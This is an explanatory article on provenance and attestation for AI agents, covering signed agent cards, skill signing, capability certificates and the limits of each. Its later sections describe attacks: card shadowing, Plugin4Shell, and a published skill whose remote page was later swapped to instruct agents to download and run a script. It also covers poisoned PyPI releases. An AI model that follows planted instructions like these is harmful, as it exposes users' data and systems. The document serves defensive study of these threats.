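# Provenance and Behavioural Attestation for AI Agents

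## What agents claim about themselves and how a claim can be checked

Provenance and behavioural attestation are two kinds of evidence about AI agents. Provenance is the record of where software or data came from, who made it and how. A behavioural attestation is a signed statement that others can check about what an agent did or how well it did it. Both now matter in practice because agents pass work to agents that belong to strangers, and whoever orders the work seldom watches it being done.

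Here, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. A tool is a function the model can request by name, such as a database search or a command that deletes a file. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness finds the tool requests in that text, makes the calls and returns the results to the model. The harness usually also keeps a record of those calls and results, called the execution log. Developers extend agents with skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. An agent's capability, or what it can actually do, depends on its model, tools, skills and permissions, so changing any of these can change its capability.

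### How agents find tools and each other

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between a harness and a tool. In its July release notes, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The harness, which the MCP documentation calls the host, opens a separate connection to each tool server. Each server receives only what it needs for its own calls, and the full conversation stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that no tool server can confirm everything an agent did, and only the agent's own operator has the complete record.

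A tool server describes its tools to the harness, and the description can include hints that a tool only reads, may destroy something, does no further harm if called again, or reaches outside a closed system. When developers first discussed these hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, co-creator of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. As a compromise, the protocol requires clients to treat every hint as untrusted unless it comes from a server they already trust, and a tool without hints counts as one that may write, destroy and reach outside. The protocol's maintainers wrote in March that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They argued that if a label's value depends on its being true, access controls or the running system should provide the guarantee rather than the label.

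Agents find other agents through a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). Google published it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, two months later. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Google, Microsoft and AWS have built A2A into their platforms. An agent that offers services publishes an agent card, a short structured document at a fixed address on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name and provider, where to send requests, how to log in, and what the agent offers. A2A also calls these offerings "skills", but they are only advertisements, each with a name, a description, some tags and sample requests. Below, "skill" always means the installable package.

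A2A treats the agent on the other end as opaque. The client gets the agent's card, a task number and the task's states, such as "completed", but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The other agent sets the "completed" state itself. A client that relies on A2A alone therefore has only the other agent's promise before the work and its one-word report afterwards. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes such cards as "designed for discovery and routing, not for enforcement".

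### A file copy and five claims

Suppose agent A needs a file copied to a second site. It finds agent B through B's card and hires it to make the copy within 30 seconds. B claims that its copying skill comes from a publisher, P; that it runs a model, M; that its log shows what it did; that it meets the deadline in 95% of its jobs; and that it touches nothing except the file and the copy.

On its own, A can check only whether the file has arrived at the second site, and that does not establish any of the five claims. The first concerns history, the second concerns the present state of a machine that A cannot enter, and the third concerns events inside that machine. The 95% figure is a statistic about jobs that A mostly did not order. The claim to touch nothing else is the hardest to establish because it is a negative, and even a long log of accurate entries does not prove it if the log can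 omit an entry.

Businesses face the same difficulty even without computers, and they use auditors. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre that opened in November 2026 with a £2.4 million government grant, gives the example of a supplier whose agent claims that the supplier has a low carbon footprint and sound finances. The buyer's agent cannot check these claims because the records are confidential and the two firms have never dealt with each other. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* calls human audit too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale, and hypothesises that cryptographic proofs could replace it, though this has not yet been tested.

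### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes any amount of data and returns a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If A hashes the original file and the copy and gets the same result, the files are identical. But a hash doesn't show who made a file or when, and a forger can compute one as easily as anyone else. To check B's skill by its hash, A first has to get the correct hash from a source it has reason to trust.

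A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes *s* = Sign(private key, hash(*m*)). Anyone can check the signature by computing Verify(public key, hash(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no. Nobody can feasibly produce an *s* that passes without the private key, and a signature on one message fails on every other. A "yes" therefore means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not establish when they signed or whether the message is true.

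A public key is only a long number, so A still has to learn whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name for a particular period. A higher authority may have certified that authority's own key. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that no higher authority certifies and that A's operator chose to accept in advance. Web browsers check sites this way, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that clients check an agent's server the same way when they connect.

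### What attestation is

An attestation is a signed statement about a system that others can check and rely on. The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The document describes an architecture without prescribing a protocol. The attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are known-good values from a manufacturer or another competent source, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result and its own rules to decide whether to proceed. The evidence must also be fresh, meaning that it still reflects the attester's latest state.

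In the file-copying case, B is the attester and A is the relying party. P might publish the hash of its copying skill as the reference value, which a verifier would compare with the hash in B's evidence. A can be its own verifier, or it can use an outside one in two ways. B can obtain a result once and show it to all its customers, like a passport. Or B can give its evidence to A, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer does with a background check. The passport method needs fewer calls to the verifier, but the result can go out of date. The background check gives an up-to-date result, but A can do nothing while the verifier is offline.

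Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into an attesting environment, which takes the measurements, and a target environment, which is measured. The design has to keep the target environment from feeding false information to the attesting environment. When a computer starts, for example, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. In this scheme, a component does not normally make claims about itself. An agent's harness could follow the same pattern by hashing a skill file before the model reads it. A model that reports on its own work cannot follow the pattern, because it is both the attesting environment and the target environment.

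Researchers in trusted computing, the field of security chips from which much of this vocabulary comes, used the phrase "behavioural attestation" before there were AI agents. Their standard method was to report a hash of each program a machine had loaded. The hash changes with every update, even a harmless one, and doesn't show what the program does after it loads. Some researchers therefore proposed attesting a program's conduct instead, such as whether it had kept to a stated policy. For agents, the phrase now also covers quality of service, such as B's 95%.

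Attestation is easy to confuse with authentication, which establishes who is speaking. A can know that it is talking to B and still know nothing about B's skill or its model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Reputation is what others report about B. It summarises many jobs, which a single attestation cannot, but a newcomer has none. A guarantee settles who pays if the copy fails. It can be worth more to A than any evidence, because A gets its money back even if all five claims were false, provided there is somebody to collect from. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

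### From a signed record to a kept promise

Suppose B returns a signed record that it copied the file in 22 seconds, with P's skill, on model M, and touched nothing else. To conclude that B did what it promised, A has to accept seven premises.

1. The party that the record names did sign it, with a key that nobody had stolen and no authority had revoked. A thief who holds B's key could sign a log for a copy that B never made.
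2. The record describes the thing now running. B may have had its copying skill inspected on Monday and replaced it on Tuesday.
3. The record was true when its author wrote it. B's log may give 22 seconds for a copy that took 50.
4. The record is complete. B may log the copy and omit that it also read the folder next to the file.
5. What the record measures bears on the promise. B may start its clock when the transfer begins, while A's 30 seconds run from the order.
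6. Whoever measured had no reason to shade the result. The 95% may come from a testing firm that B pays only for good news.
7. Somebody checks. A's harness may file the record and start the next job without opening it.

Li and Xia (2026) make several of the same distinctions in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, a conceptual paper on evidence between organisations. They separate four questions: whether a statement comes from its purported issuer, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it is acceptable under the checker's policy, and whether it is sufficient for the decision. They note that a valid signature establishes neither that an event took place nor that the account of it is complete. In the numbering above, a signature helps establish premise 1 but not premises 3 or 4.

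Small doubts about each premise also add up. If A is 95% sure of each one and they are independent, it should be only about 70% sure of all seven, since 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. If a premise fails, B may still have done the job, but A can no longer conclude so from the record. Strengthening the weakest premise raises A's overall confidence the most, while strengthening one that is already strong, for example with a longer key, adds little.

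### Whether the named party really signed

The tools are most mature for premise 1, and A2A provides an example. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address to which clients send their work. The client then sends its file to the attacker under a familiar name. Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks call this shadowing. Version 1.0 of A2A lets the publisher sign the card, and the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes how. The publisher's software first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that the same card always yields the same bytes. It signs those bytes and attaches the signature, a key identifier and a web address where the public key can be found. The client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the key and checks the signature, and the check fails if the address has been changed.

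An attacker can get around this in two ways. The first is to leave the signature out. Signing is optional in A2A, and in the agent framework AG2, according to its manual *Card Signing*, signing and verifying are separate options that a developer has to turn on. So A is safe only if it refuses unsigned cards from agents that it expects to sign. The second is to sign the altered card with the attacker's own key and give the address of the attacker's own key list, so that the signature verifies. To catch this, A has to compare the key with a list of issuers it has already accepted. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the operator has to supply that policy, including what to do about revoked keys. As Ghumare describes it, a signature protects the integrity of the card, and whether to deal with the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. That is more accurate than the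 Linux Foundation's advertising, which calls signed cards "cryptographic identity verification".

Even if A has the right key on its list, it cannot tell the key's owner from a thief, because the check succeeds for both. How hard the key is to steal depends on where it is stored. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of protection, from an operating system that only keeps other programs away from the key, through a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor), to special hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip or tampers with its power supply. They also explain that a manufacturer that generates keys elsewhere and copies them onto its devices has to protect the generator and the path between, along with any keys used for that protection. If a device generates its own key internally and never releases it, most of these protections are unnecessary, although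 someone must still make sure that the right public key gets the certificate.

If B's tools can open the file that holds its key, anyone who persuades the model to read the file can get the key. Better hardware prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls B's harness can still use the hardware to sign anything, and A cannot distinguish this from theft of the key. Many organisations do not yet give each agent its own key. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in. If ten agents share a key, a record that relies on it cannot show which of them acted, even if nobody has stolen the key.

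### Revocation

An owner who discovers a theft asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. Forged signatures still pass the mathematical check after revocation, so A is protected only if it also looks up the certificate's current status. A's exposure is the sum of three delays: the time until the owner notices the theft, the time until the authority publishes the revocation, and the age of the status list that A keeps on file. If these are three days, one hour and twelve hours, for example, the thief has 85 hours, enough for 10,200 false records of consecutive 30-second jobs. Most of that time passes before the owner notices the theft, and no protocol shortens that delay.

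Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen credential can be used. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems, of which SPIFFE is the best known, that check certain properties of a running program and then issue it a credential for a short time. If the certificate and its key last an hour, a stolen copy stops working within an hour, even if the owner never notices the theft. However, an intruder who stays on the machine will get the next one too.

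Revoking a key also puts the dates of records in doubt. Suppose the authority revokes B's key as of Tuesday, and A holds a record dated Monday. B may have signed it on Monday, or the thief may have signed it on Wednesday and written "Monday". A can accept the record only with outside evidence of its date, such as A's own note of when it arrived or a third party's timestamp. Without that evidence, A must either reject B's honest records along with the forged ones or accept both.

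The status service may also be unavailable. Li and Xia make this a test case for any scheme of evidence between organisations. In their example, a company's agent orders the renewal of a cloud service and the company revokes the agent's authority after the request. The provider must then decide whether to honour, quarantine, reverse or challenge the action, perhaps while the status service is down. If A accepts B's record whenever it gets no answer, a thief can get around revocation by blocking the connection. If A refuses, it rejects good work during every outage. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Accepting for the moment and checking later is reasonable for a file copy that A can inspect and repeat, but not for a payment.

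### Old evidence and fresh random numbers

An agent can cheat without a stolen key. B could have made one excellent copy in March, with a genuine log and signature, and sent that same log to every customer since. In this attack, called a replay, the signature is valid and the key is B's own and has not been revoked, but the log describes a different job from A's.

The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number used only once. A generates a nonce of, say, 128 bits and sends it to B. B includes it in its evidence and signs the whole. A then verifies the signature and checks that the number matches the one it sent. Since B could not have known the number earlier, it must have signed after A sent it. Someone trying to cheat with a million stored records, each for a different nonce, would have about a 1 in 3 × 10³² chance of having one that matched.

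If A sends the nonce with the order and B's harness has to write it into the log as the job begins, B can't reuse an old log. If A sends it only afterwards, B can add it to the log from March and sign again. B could also invent a new log that includes the right nonce. The nonce doesn't protect against this, because the log would be recent but false (premise 3).

Birkholz and colleagues give two alternatives to the nonce. The attester can include a signed timestamp, but this requires a clock that the verifier has reason to trust, which many trusted execution environments lack. Or a distributor can send the same identifier to everyone at intervals, and the attester includes the latest one. A busy verifier then doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each attester, but evidence from earlier in the same interval still counts as fresh. For A and B, who deal with each other once, the nonce is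 the simplest of the three.

Even a correct nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older, for example when a device takes measurements at start-up, stores them, and signs them later when a verifier contacts it. B's harness could hash the copying skill on Monday morning, load another version at noon, and on Tuesday sign Monday's hash together with A's new nonce. The signature would be genuine and a few seconds old, but the hash would accurately describe a version that B no longer runs.

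## Tying a capability to its origin

B's first claim was that its copying skill comes from publisher P. B's harness can check this when it installs the skill. Before release, P hashes the skill's files, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs a statement about how it built the files, and enters the signature in a public log. The harness checks the hashes, manifest, signed statement, and log entry before the model reads any of the skill.

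### Hashing and signing a folder

A skill arrives as a folder. The instructions are in its main file, SKILL.md, and the scripts and any reference texts sit beside it. P's software hashes each file and writes a manifest with one entry per file, giving the file's path and its hash. It puts the entries into canonical form, hashes the result and signs that hash:

*H* = SHA-256(canonical({(path₁, SHA-256(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, SHA-256(fileₙ))}))

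One signature is enough for the whole folder, because changing a byte in any file changes that file's hash, which changes the manifest and *H*.

NVIDIA signs whole skill folders in a format of this kind. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature sits in its own file at the top of the folder and covers all the other contents. Verification fails if the folder contains a file the signature doesn't cover, unless the user turns this check off. A model may read any file it finds in the folder, so without the check, an attacker who couldn't alter SKILL.md could still add instructions in another file.

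The verifier also needs NVIDIA's root certificate as a trust anchor, which NVIDIA offers for download from its public skills repository. Anyone who took over that repository could replace the certificate along with the skills, so it is safer to download the certificate once and keep it than to download it with each skill. NVIDIA also advises publishers to scan and review a skill before they sign it, since the signature proves only that the skill is the one they signed.

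### The build statement and the public log

P's signature on the finished folder does not show which source code the files came from. If someone slips a changed script into the folder just before P signs, the signature is still valid. The in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore projects deal with different parts of this problem, and *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes what each contributes.

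in-toto records the steps of production. Each step, such as fetching the source or packing the folder, leaves a signed record, and a verifier can check that the expected steps produced the files it received. The project later defined a general form for such statements, with a subject (the artefact), a type, and the claims themselves. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, uses that form for build provenance, that is, for claims about which source and which build process produced an artefact. Sigstore makes signing cheaper. It ties short-lived keys to identities that people already have, and it records the signatures in a public log.

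Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes the Sigstore procedure for agent cards. With P's skill in place of the card, it would run as follows:

1. P's automated build job runs on GitHub, a site that hosts software repositories, and identifies itself to Sigstore with the identity that GitHub gives it.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks this identity and issues a certificate for a signing key. The certificate is valid for minutes.
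3. The job signs the skill together with its SLSA provenance, which names the source repository, the exact version of the source and the build job.
4. Rekor, a public log to which entries can only be added, records the signature, the certificate and the provenance.
5. The job discards the private key.

P then has no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. The log entry also gives outside evidence of when P signed, which a verifier needs because the certificate expired long ago. And P can watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. The weak point is now P's GitHub account, since anyone who can change P's build job can sign as P.

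At installation, the harness hashes the folder it received and verifies the signature against the Fulcio certificate. It checks that the signer is the expected repository and build job, confirms the entry in Rekor, and reads the source version. As with agent cards, checking the signer is essential, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name.

Red Hat built these checks into Rossoctl, its open-source software for managing agents on a company's servers. Operators can first run it in an audit mode that logs failures without blocking anything. Once they turn on enforcement, it blocks any card whose signature fails but still accepts unsigned cards, on the grounds that their owners have not yet started signing. This lets an organisation adopt signing gradually but leaves the same loophole as A2A's optional signatures.

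### Lists of contents and records of process

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside an artefact, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format. When somebody finds a flaw in a software package, its users can search their SBOMs for every product that contains the package. An SBOM does not record how the components got there. P's list might show that the copying skill uses a certain compression library, but not whether a person or an agent chose it, or whether anyone reviewed the choice. Kainan and Hershman point out that adding the name of an AI model to the list doesn't help with this, because the model is then listed as just another component.

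Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record of how agents write software. Software around the harness logs each agent session, including prompts, tool calls and results. When the work ends in a commit (a saved change to a repository), that software signs an in-toto statement with the commit as its subject. The statement cites each session log by its hash and names the harness, the models where known and the person accountable. It can also list the tools and reviewers. In their worked example, three sessions produce one commit. If a tool later turns out to be malicious, a company using this system can search for the sessions that used the tool and find the commits they affected.

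Before the commit goes into use, a gate outside the agent checks the signature and the hash of every cited log, and blocks the commit if the evidence is missing. Implementation details can make the gate ineffective. GitHub, for example, treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds no evidence. The signing key and the logs must also be out of reach of the agent's tools. Even then, a session that the logging software didn't capture leaves no evidence for the gate to check. Kainan and Hershman describe this design but don't report a system in operation.

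Similarly, an agent may not use all its skills on a job. B may have forty skills installed and use two of them for A's copy. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Skill Bill of Materials" for a single run. It would record which skills the harness offered to the model, which it loaded or excluded, and their versions, and link these to the relevant permission decisions. The harness could write the record during the run, or someone could assemble it afterwards from existing logs. A could then learn that B had loaded version 3 of P's skill for A's job, which an inventory of B's forty skills would not show.

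This too is a proposal that combines features of existing systems and research prototypes. When Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their reference architecture, 14 of the 15 gaps or partial solutions were in the layer that handles evidence and feedback. They warn that an incomplete record can give false assurance. Also, a log entry showing that the model read a skill file does not prove that it followed the instructions.

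### How far registries had adopted signing

Most skills lack this evidence. In June 2026, *skills registry threat models* (2026) found that provenance attestations for skills were mostly absent. Some registries had them only for plugins, which are larger bundles that can include skills. A skill's "version" often meant whatever its repository held at download. Installers that kept a record typically included the name and version but no hash, even though the registry had often already computed one. B could therefore install "version 1" twice and get different files, with no record that would reveal the difference.

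Many marketplaces do not hold the files they list. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. ClawHub hosts and reviews the skills it lists, while the other two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, link to outside repositories. For 21,800 listings, the skill was no longer in the repository. The researchers also found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over. Listings for 121 skills depended on these repositories, including one skill with more than 1,000 recorded installations. After a takeover, the listing looks the same, but a harness that had kept the hash of the original files would detect any change to them.

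In the autumn, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nine supported skills and four could get them from remote registries. One of the eleven, OpenClaw, sends installations through an approval step that verifies the source's provenance. In November, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reported that some registries had begun to list or sign skills only after testing agents with and without them, citing NVIDIA as an example. It also mentions a directory that advertises more than 276,000 skills.

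*Skill-Composer* (2026), from the same month, describes a method for an agent to choose its own combination of skills from several marketplaces. The method selects skills on capability alone, and its developers call the lack of any security check a real gap. They note that a marketplace's record doesn't show who published a skill, whether anyone maintains it, or what it may do once installed. By late 2026, publishers could sign skills with existing tools, as NVIDIA did, but most skills still seem to have reached agents unsigned.

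### A certificate for the whole capability set

Even if every skill B has carries a valid signature, A still doesn't know which skills B has. B's operator could add a genuine, signed web browser tool the day after A approved B for copying files, and B's identity certificate would remain valid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) calls this silent capability escalation. A language model receives both tool definitions and user messages as text, but tool definitions determine what an agent can do and rarely change, while messages influence what it actually does and change all the time. Zhou argues that existing security systems fail to separate the two.

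Zhou's framework has three requirements. An agent's identity must be tied to its full set of capabilities, others must be able to verify that it ran the model it declared, and its interactions must leave records that reveal tampering. The second and third rest on re-running the model and on a signed ledger. For the first, Zhou extends the format of ordinary web certificates. An agent's certificate names the agent, its public key, the issuer above it, its model and its period of validity, and sets limits on what it may access and delegate. It also contains the skills manifest hash:

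*H*cert = SHA-256(canonical({(name₁, version₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (nameₙ, versionₙ, *h*ₙ, *P*ₙ)}))

Here *hᵢ* is the hash of one skill's or tool's code and *Pᵢ* its permissions. When the agent asks for access at time *t*, the verifier recomputes the hash from the current set to get *H*(*t*), and may grant access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*cert. The hash doesn't include conversations, memories or user preferences, so changes to them don't invalidate B's certificate.

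The verifier goes through four phases and refuses access at the first failure:

1. **Chain.** The chain of certificates must start at an authority the verifier trusts, and every signature in it must be valid. Each certificate must also stay within the limits of the one above it, with no higher access tier, no additional models, no higher rate of requests, and strictly less room to delegate further.
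2. **Capabilities.** The hash of the current skills and tools must equal the certified one.
3. **Access.** The requested access must lie within the tier that the agent's certificate allows.
4. **Revocation.** No authority may have revoked the certificate.

Say that B's certificate covers two tools, one for reading files and one for copying them. At first the hashes match, and B gets access to A's file store. Then B's operator installs a web browser tool, so the manifest has three entries and a different hash. B's next request passes the first phase, because its certificate is still genuine, but fails the second, even if B has never used the browser and is only requesting to copy a file. B can regain access by removing the browser. To keep the browser, B needs a new certificate, which under Zhou's first requirement takes explicit approval by a person or an organisation.

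In Zhou's tests on a laptop, hashing a manifest of ten tools took about 5 microseconds and verifying the certificates took about 97, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the certificate adds almost no computing time. Renewal may be more of a burden, since ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and entries that cover a range of versions. Both make the system more convenient but undermine its purpose. If a certificate accepts any version 2 of a tool, the tool's code can change without anyone approving it.

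The comparison also requires giving the verification procedure an accurate list of current tools. If B's harness supplies the list, it could omit the browser and submit only Monday's two tools. This is a known problem with attesters that measure themselves. The measurement has to come from something B's operator doesn't control, or at least from a gateway that all of B's tool calls must pass through.

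General-purpose tools also weaken the certificate. If B's certified set includes a command line, B may be able to use it to download web pages, and the hash will stay the same because B has gained no new tool. Zhou acknowledges that we can know an agent can execute code without knowing what code it will execute.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, uses a separate signed credential for each skill or tool instead of one hash for all of them. When an agent installs a skill, the software beneath it verifies the distributor's signature. The agent then presents a credential, bound to its own identity, for every skill it advertises. B therefore can't advertise a skill without a credential for it, but it can still have skills it doesn't advertise, and B's promise to touch nothing else depends on those hidden skills. A hash over the complete set would cover them,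 provided the list is accurate.

### Closed-source tools

For an open-source tool, *hᵢ* is the hash of the source code. Outsiders can't see a closed-source tool's code, so Zhou hashes its public description, which consists of its name, version, and input and output formats. Zhou concedes that the provider can then change the tool without changing the hash. For example, B might send A's file through a commercial transfer service whose provider starts keeping copies of everything on Wednesday. The description hasn't changed since Tuesday, so *H*(*t*) still equals *H*cert and B gets access.

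Zhou proposes re-running recorded jobs and checking whether the outputs change. This may catch an altered tool that gives different results, but it wouldn't catch a transfer service that delivers the file correctly and keeps a copy. For closed tools, the certificate shows only what the provider says it offers. Closed tools are common because many of the tools agents use run on other companies' servers.

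### Proving one property without showing the manifest

A needs B's complete manifest to recompute the hash. Sharing the manifest is harmless within one company, but between companies it may reveal which proprietary tools and model B uses. Zhou therefore offers a second version of the certificate that uses BBS+ signatures. The issuer signs the certificate as a list of separate values. B can then use the signature to derive a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces A that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

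B can reveal some of the values, hide the rest, and prove facts about the hidden ones. If A accepts only two models, B can prove that its model is one of them without revealing which. The proof shows that B holds a valid signature from an issuer A trusts, that the values B reveals are the ones the issuer signed, and that the hidden values meet the stated conditions. B also proves that its current manifest hash matches the certified one, so adding a browser would still invalidate the proof.

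In Zhou's tests, B needed about 14.7 milliseconds to generate such a proof and A needed about 13.8 to check it. The check takes roughly 142 times as long as the basic one but is still short compared with most tool calls. The loss of information is a bigger drawback for A than the delay. If researchers report a flaw in version 3 of P's copying skill, a customer with the full manifest can look up whether B uses that version, while a customer with only the proof has to ask B for another one. The proof also doesn't protect against a dishonest list of current tools, because it starts from the same list.

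### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

These hashes are useless unless somebody compares them (premise 7). A flaw in four widely used coding agents shows how easily that comparison can be omitted. Marketplaces for these agents often "pin" a plugin: they review its code at one commit and record that commit's 40-character hash. The agent should then install exactly the reviewed code, even if the repository later changes. GitHub promised this protection in the documentation for its Copilot agent, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes.

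AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, revealed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit from its repository but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone in control of the repository could return different code, and the agent would install it and still report the pinned commit. The attacker might be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen the author's password, or a new owner of the repository. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and the user clicked on nothing. AIR argues that only a change to the agent can fully fix the flaw, because the agent fetches the code.

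The missing check would have the agent work out which commit is on the disk after the download, compare it with the pin, and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line. AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. The table shows the situation on 27 September, when Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Coding agent | Fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
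|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not patch it |

Anthropic's release notes do not mention the fix. AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and its announcement says that customers of both were unaffected. But the public change log for Codex lists a new check of exactly this kind, which supports AIR's account of the flaw. AIR's "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not victims.

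If B's harness had copied the pinned hash into a signed statement about its plugins, the evidence A received would also have been wrong. The statement would have named the reviewed commit while B was running other code, yet A would have found a valid signature and a hash that matched the marketplace's entry. The hash in the evidence is useful only if it is computed from the installed files.

A signature check on the installed folder would have stopped the attackers who controlled the repository but could not sign as the publisher. It would not have stopped a publisher who turned malicious, or a thief who also controlled the publisher's build job, because either could have signed the new code. The comparison with the pinned hash catches all of these attackers, because the reviewer chose that hash before the code changed.

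## What a genuine origin leaves unproved

A valid signature on P's copying skill supports the conclusions that nobody has altered the files since they were signed and that the signing key belongs to P. It doesn't show that the skill is safe to run, because the check involves only the bytes and the key, and a harmful skill can pass it too. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a program contains no malware because the operating system's vendor signed it. In three cases from 2026, some of the evidence of origin was genuine, but the software could still harm its users.

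### A skill with instructions on someone else's server

AIR, the security firm that later disclosed Plugin4Shell, published a skill as an experiment. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill offered a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a repository of 156 skills that had about 36,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill shared the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

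The skill sent the agent to a documentation page on a domain that AIR controlled, rather than containing the installation steps itself. At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the Skills.sh marketplace rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same method to read files or reach internal systems.

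*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 23 June that the skill had reached about 26,000 agents. That figure comes only from AIR, which was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. There is better evidence that the method works, because three weeks earlier the security firm Trail of Bits had got skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh.

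AIR did not have to change the skill after the review, because the harmful instructions were on a web server. A hash covers only what is in the folder, so it would still have matched any pin. If AIR had signed the folder, the signature would still have verified, and the author would still have been AIR. P could avoid this by packing everything its skill needs into the folder, as Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Technical Report*. P could also list the hash of each external page in the manifest, but then the skill would stop working whenever somebody edited one of those pages, even to fix a typo.

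Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious depended on remote code or instructions that nobody could verify in advance. One such skill came from Moltbook, a social network for agents. It runs every few hours and downloads a new copy of its own instructions whenever the site announces a new version. Moltbook's operator could use the skill to take over the agents of all 1.5 million users.

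### Poisoned releases under Microsoft's name

On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's kit for building agents, to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month. Version 1.26.1 was uploaded at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08 (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*). Every time Python started, even if no program used agent-framework, both versions searched the machine for passwords, access tokens and cloud credentials and sent them to a public web service. The attacker received at most 50 of these transmissions, according to Read, but each could contain working credentials.

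The uploads seem to have bypassed Microsoft's release process. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Microsoft normally uploads the finished package with its source code and a core package of the same version number. Version 1.26.1 came without source code and still relied on version 1.26.0 of the core.

Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, summarises the work of four security firms and concludes that the attacker had valid PyPI credentials for the project. One of the firms, Aikido, found signs that someone had unpacked a genuine release, added files by hand and uploaded the result. Another, StepSecurity, reported that a new maintainer account had joined the project shortly before the uploads, but nobody else had confirmed this. The attacker uploaded the second version about two minutes after PyPI had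 quarantined the first, so they still had access then. Five days after the attack, Microsoft had not said how it happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

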